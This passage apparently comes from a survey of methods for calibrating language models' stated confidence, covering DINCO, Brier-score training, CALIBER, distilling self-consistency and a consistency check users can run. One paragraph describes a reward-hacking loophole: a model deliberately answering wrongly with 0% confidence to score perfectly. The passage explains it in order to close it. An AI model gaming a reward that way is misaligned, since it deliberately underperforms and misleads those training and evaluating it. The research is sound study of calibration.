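A model's confidence in one claim is easier to interpret next to its confidence in the alternatives. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, describe a model that lacks reliable information about when Kang Ji-hwan, a South Korean actor, was born. It might assign 60% confidence to 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to 1990. The probabilities of two different birth years can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of these numbers is too high.

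Their method, DINCO, which they presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, uses such conflicts to correct the number. The model first answers the question and generates rival answers. It then rates each claim separately, and a small second model checks which rivals repeat each other and which really contradict the answer. The corrected confidence in the original claim c₀ is

f(c₀) ÷ β, where β = max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × u(c) × d(c)).

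Here f is the model's confidence in a claim, and the sum runs over the rivals c. The weight u(c) is smaller for rivals that repeat one another, and d(c) is smaller for rivals that don't contradict c₀. The 1 in the formula prevents the correction from raising confidence.

Suppose the model gives 60% to 1980, 60% to each of two differently worded claims for 1990, and 30% to 1977. The two claims for 1990 get a u of 0.5 each, and all the rivals fully contradict 1980, so

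β = 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.30 = 1.50.

The corrected confidence in the answer 1980 is 0.60 ÷ 1.50 = 0.40. DINCO then averages this with sampling agreement. If one in five new answers is 1980, the final figure is (0.40 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.30, half the model's original figure.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that the problem comes from suggestibility, meaning that a model with little knowledge of a topic becomes more confident in a claim because the claim is in the prompt. They had Qwen3-8B rate its confidence in ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Ideally, it would give all ten low ratings when it couldn't answer the question. It did so for some of those questions, but its total confidence was higher on average for the questions it got wrong than for those it got right.

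Part of this difference may have a simpler cause. When the model's own answer is wrong, one of the rival answers may be right and deserve a high rating. But the ratings still shouldn't total well above 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also concede that the behavior may not be strictly irrational, because someone mentioning a claim can be a reason to take it more seriously. That reason doesn't apply when the model invented the claim itself.

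The table compares DINCO with two simpler measures. The original confidence is P(True), and the last row shows a version that uses only written numbers, as most users would have to.

| Model and questions | Measure | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | Original confidence | 0.240 | 0.817 |
| | Sampling agreement | 0.236 | 0.785 |
| | DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1, hard factual questions | Original confidence | 0.547 | 0.644 |
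| | Sampling agreement | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| | DINCO | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| | DINCO, written numbers only | 0.161 | 0.605 |

DINCO clearly improves calibration. But when it relied only on written confidence numbers, it was worse than agreement among sampled answers at distinguishing GPT-4.1's right answers from its wrong ones. DINCO used about 32% more computation than sampling ten answers, though sampling a hundred didn't match DINCO for Qwen3-8B on trivia.

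DINCO would not remove the effect of a good story, because its formula assumes that suggestibility inflates the claim and its rivals by about the same factor, and a story usually favors one claim. Suppose a story raises the model's confidence in a false answer to 0.90 and leaves its confidence in the true one at 0.30. Dividing both by β, which is 1.20, gives 0.75 and 0.25. These add up to 1, but the model's confidence in the false answer is still three times its confidence in the true one.

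### Training on a scoring rule

Developers can also train a model to state better-calibrated confidence levels. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could learn to state well-calibrated confidence in its own answers, and that it stayed moderately calibrated when the type of question changed. Many newer methods penalize the model's stated confidence using the Brier score, a measure of squared error.

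To see why this score rewards honesty, suppose a model's answer has a probability q of being right, and the model states p. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Stating a different number doesn't change the last term, so the model does best when p = q. A penalty equal to the plain gap between p and the outcome would not make p = q the best choice. The table shows both penalties for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

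| Stated confidence | Expected squared penalty | Expected plain penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain penalty, the model should claim certainty whenever it is more than 50% sure.

The Brier score has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence gets a perfect score. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* closes this loophole with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. This is the same as giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. The expected reward is

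q² − (p − q)²,

so the model still does best by stating p = q, but it also earns more when its answers are more likely to be right. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, this training lowered the calibration error on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%.

The same study also trained a model to write a warning marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and nothing with it. Under this reward, using the marker pays when

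3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q),

which means when the chance of being right is below about 57%. After training, the marker appeared in 59% of wrong responses across six sets of questions, up from 38%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but much of that may have come from better formatting, since the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%. A marker in the reasoning can prompt a search for evidence before the model settles on an answer, which a number at the end comes too late to do.

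None of this guarantees that confidence will follow evidence in other settings, because the Brier score also rewards a model for trusting plausibility if plausible answers are usually right in training. The score penalizes small errors only slightly. If a story raises stated confidence from 70% to 80% when 70% is correct, the expected penalty increases by only 0.01. To train a model to ignore such stories, developers would have to include many of them in training, attached equally often to right and wrong answers.

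### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem. After answering, it estimates the chance that this answer is right. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. If five of eight attempts succeed, the target for the first estimate is 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625 in every attempt, and the target for the second is 1 in the five successful attempts and 0 in the other three. Training rewards the model for answering correctly and for keeping the squared error of each estimate low.

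Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and also tested them on other subjects. The table gives the smaller model's calibration errors. "Correctness only" is ordinary training, which rewards right answers regardless of confidence.

| Questions | Accuracy with CALIBER | Before training | Correctness only | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
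| Mathematics | 78.0% | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 |
| Trivia | 63.0% | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 |
| Graduate-level science | 38.2% | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 |
| Very hard factual questions | 5.0% | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 |

Training on correctness alone made calibration worse outside mathematics. CALIBER did much better everywhere, but its error was still about 30 percentage points on the hardest questions. The mathematics results may look slightly too good, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report. The other three rows don't have this problem.

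Comparing the two numbers also shows whether reasoning added useful information. In the smaller model, confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points from the first number to the second when the answer was right, and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. If the model had simply become surer as its argument got longer, confidence would have risen in both cases. The changes are small, but they differ between right and wrong answers as they should, unlike the token-level confidence in the studies of reasoning, which rose for both.

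Calibration depended on the targets as well as on asking for two numbers. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, the smaller model's calibration error rose from 0.082 to 0.128 on trivia and from 0.296 to 0.529 on the hardest questions, though it fell slightly on mathematics.

CALIBER requires access to the model's parameters, problems with checkable answers and many attempts per problem. The models' accuracy on mathematics was 0.9 and 1.6 points lower than with training on correctness alone. The first confidence number can't depend on reasoning that the model hasn't written yet, but a story in the user's prompt could still affect both confidence numbers.

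### Learning from repeated answers

Agreement among sampled answers is often a better guide than stated confidence in small models, but it requires many answers to every question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested whether Gemma 3 4B could learn to express the same information in the confidence it states after a single answer. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Further training taught it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Setting these targets requires knowing the correct answers, so they don't measure agreement alone.

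Under the preregistered plan, the model trained only on questions where its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. But it got most of these questions right all ten times, so nearly every confidence target was 95% and it had no examples of low confidence to learn from. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, about chance, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

A second, unplanned attempt used all 2,000 questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. In a control run with the targets shuffled between questions, the AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets. But the model now almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence. Answers with 5% confidence were right 22% of the time, and those with 95% were right 77% of the time. The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it was a poor estimate of the probability that an answer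 was right. Accuracy was still about 7.5 points lower than before training.

Stronger models may gain little from matching their stated confidence to the agreement among their repeated answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared the two measures on 99 trivia questions. For DeepSeek Flash, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.765 for agreement with three further answers. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 0.937 and 0.790. The two models gave 17 wrong answers in total, and in six of those cases all three further answers repeated the mistake, so repeated answers from one model are not always independent evidence. These figures are rough because there were so few mistakes, but the gap between the measures is large.

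### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation*, Jhang tested a similar method on recent models by asking for five weighted estimates in one reply. For the claim that Tomasz drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club, GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%. Their weighted average was 1.9%, almost the same as its direct answer of 2%.

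The method had no consistent benefit across models and tasks. In one test, Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how probable the event was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates moved GPT-OSS-120B 10.7 points further from 100%, but moved Claude Sonnet 5.5 4.2 points closer. The worsening in GPT-OSS-120B was the only result among 45 preregistered tests of various judgment biases that clearly exceeded the effect size Jhang had set in advance as large enough to matter.

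A follow-up experiment separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking models to give weights increased their average error on probability problems by 2.75 points. Using those weights to average the estimates, instead of counting them all equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 points. So asking for weights changed the estimates themselves. Five estimates in one reply are also not independent, because the model produces each one after the earlier ones are already in the text.

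### A check that anyone can run

A user who can't see a model's probabilities can still test its confidence by asking it to rate several versions of a claim. Suppose the user gives the model a short account of the restaurant fire and asks about versions of the claim that faulty wiring caused it. The ratings in the table are invented to illustrate a model that does badly.

| What the model rates | Stated probability |
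|---|---|
| Faulty wiring caused the fire | 40% |
| The same claim, reworded | 44% |
| Faulty wiring behind the dishwasher, which the owner had put off replacing, caused the fire | 55% |
| A pan left on the stove caused it | 35% |
| A cigarette caused it | 25% |
| Something else caused it | 20% |
| The first claim, after sentences about the waiters and the napkins | 60% |
| The first claim, after an inspector's report of melted wiring where the fire began | 75% |

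Each question should be asked in a separate conversation, because a model that sees related claims together can adjust its probabilities to fit, which hides their inconsistency. When Jhang put related statements in one prompt instead of asking about each separately, the probability of the combined statement relative to one of its parts fell by 2.3 to 3.4 points in four of the model setups.

The reworded claim shows how much stated confidence changes when only the wording does. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in equivalent ways, and the numbers changed by 4 to 8 points on average. The wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. A difference of 5 points on one claim therefore means very little. If the differences between two versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 25 claims has a standard error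 of 10 ÷ √25 = 2 points, so an evaluator could detect an average shift of 5 points.

In the example, the detailed claim gets 55% and the bare claim 40%. This breaks the conjunction rule by more than rewording would explain, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, or whether the cause is the story, the wording or how the model interprets "probable". Even if the detailed claim got a lower number than the bare claim, that number might still be far too high. For example, if the dishwasher detail has only a 20% chance of being true given faulty wiring, a drop from 40% to 35% is much too small.

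The model's confidence levels for the four possible causes add up to 120%. If exactly one of the four must be the cause, at least one of those levels is too high. Dividing each by the total, as DINCO does, lowers the confidence in faulty wiring from 40% to 33%. But the total can't show whether the model has favored the wrong cause, because the levels could add up to 100% however the model ranked the four.

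The sentences about the waiters and the napkins raise the model's stated confidence from 40% to 60%, although they fit every cause of the fire equally well. If the prompt states that someone added these sentences without knowing what caused the fire, a rise shows that text containing no evidence can change the stated confidence. To find out whether coherence causes the rise, the user would also have to try the same sentences in a jumbled order.

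Even if the empty sentences had no effect, more specific support could still sway the model, as it did most of the people who judged the pictures. If the model's stated confidence also stays at 40% after the inspector's report, it is not responding to evidence.

A user with a single claim can't tell from this whether the original 40% was a good estimate. An evaluator can learn more by running the check on many claims with known answers, half of them false. Comparing the changes in confidence for true and false claims would show whether empty support only makes the model more lenient or also makes it worse at telling them apart.
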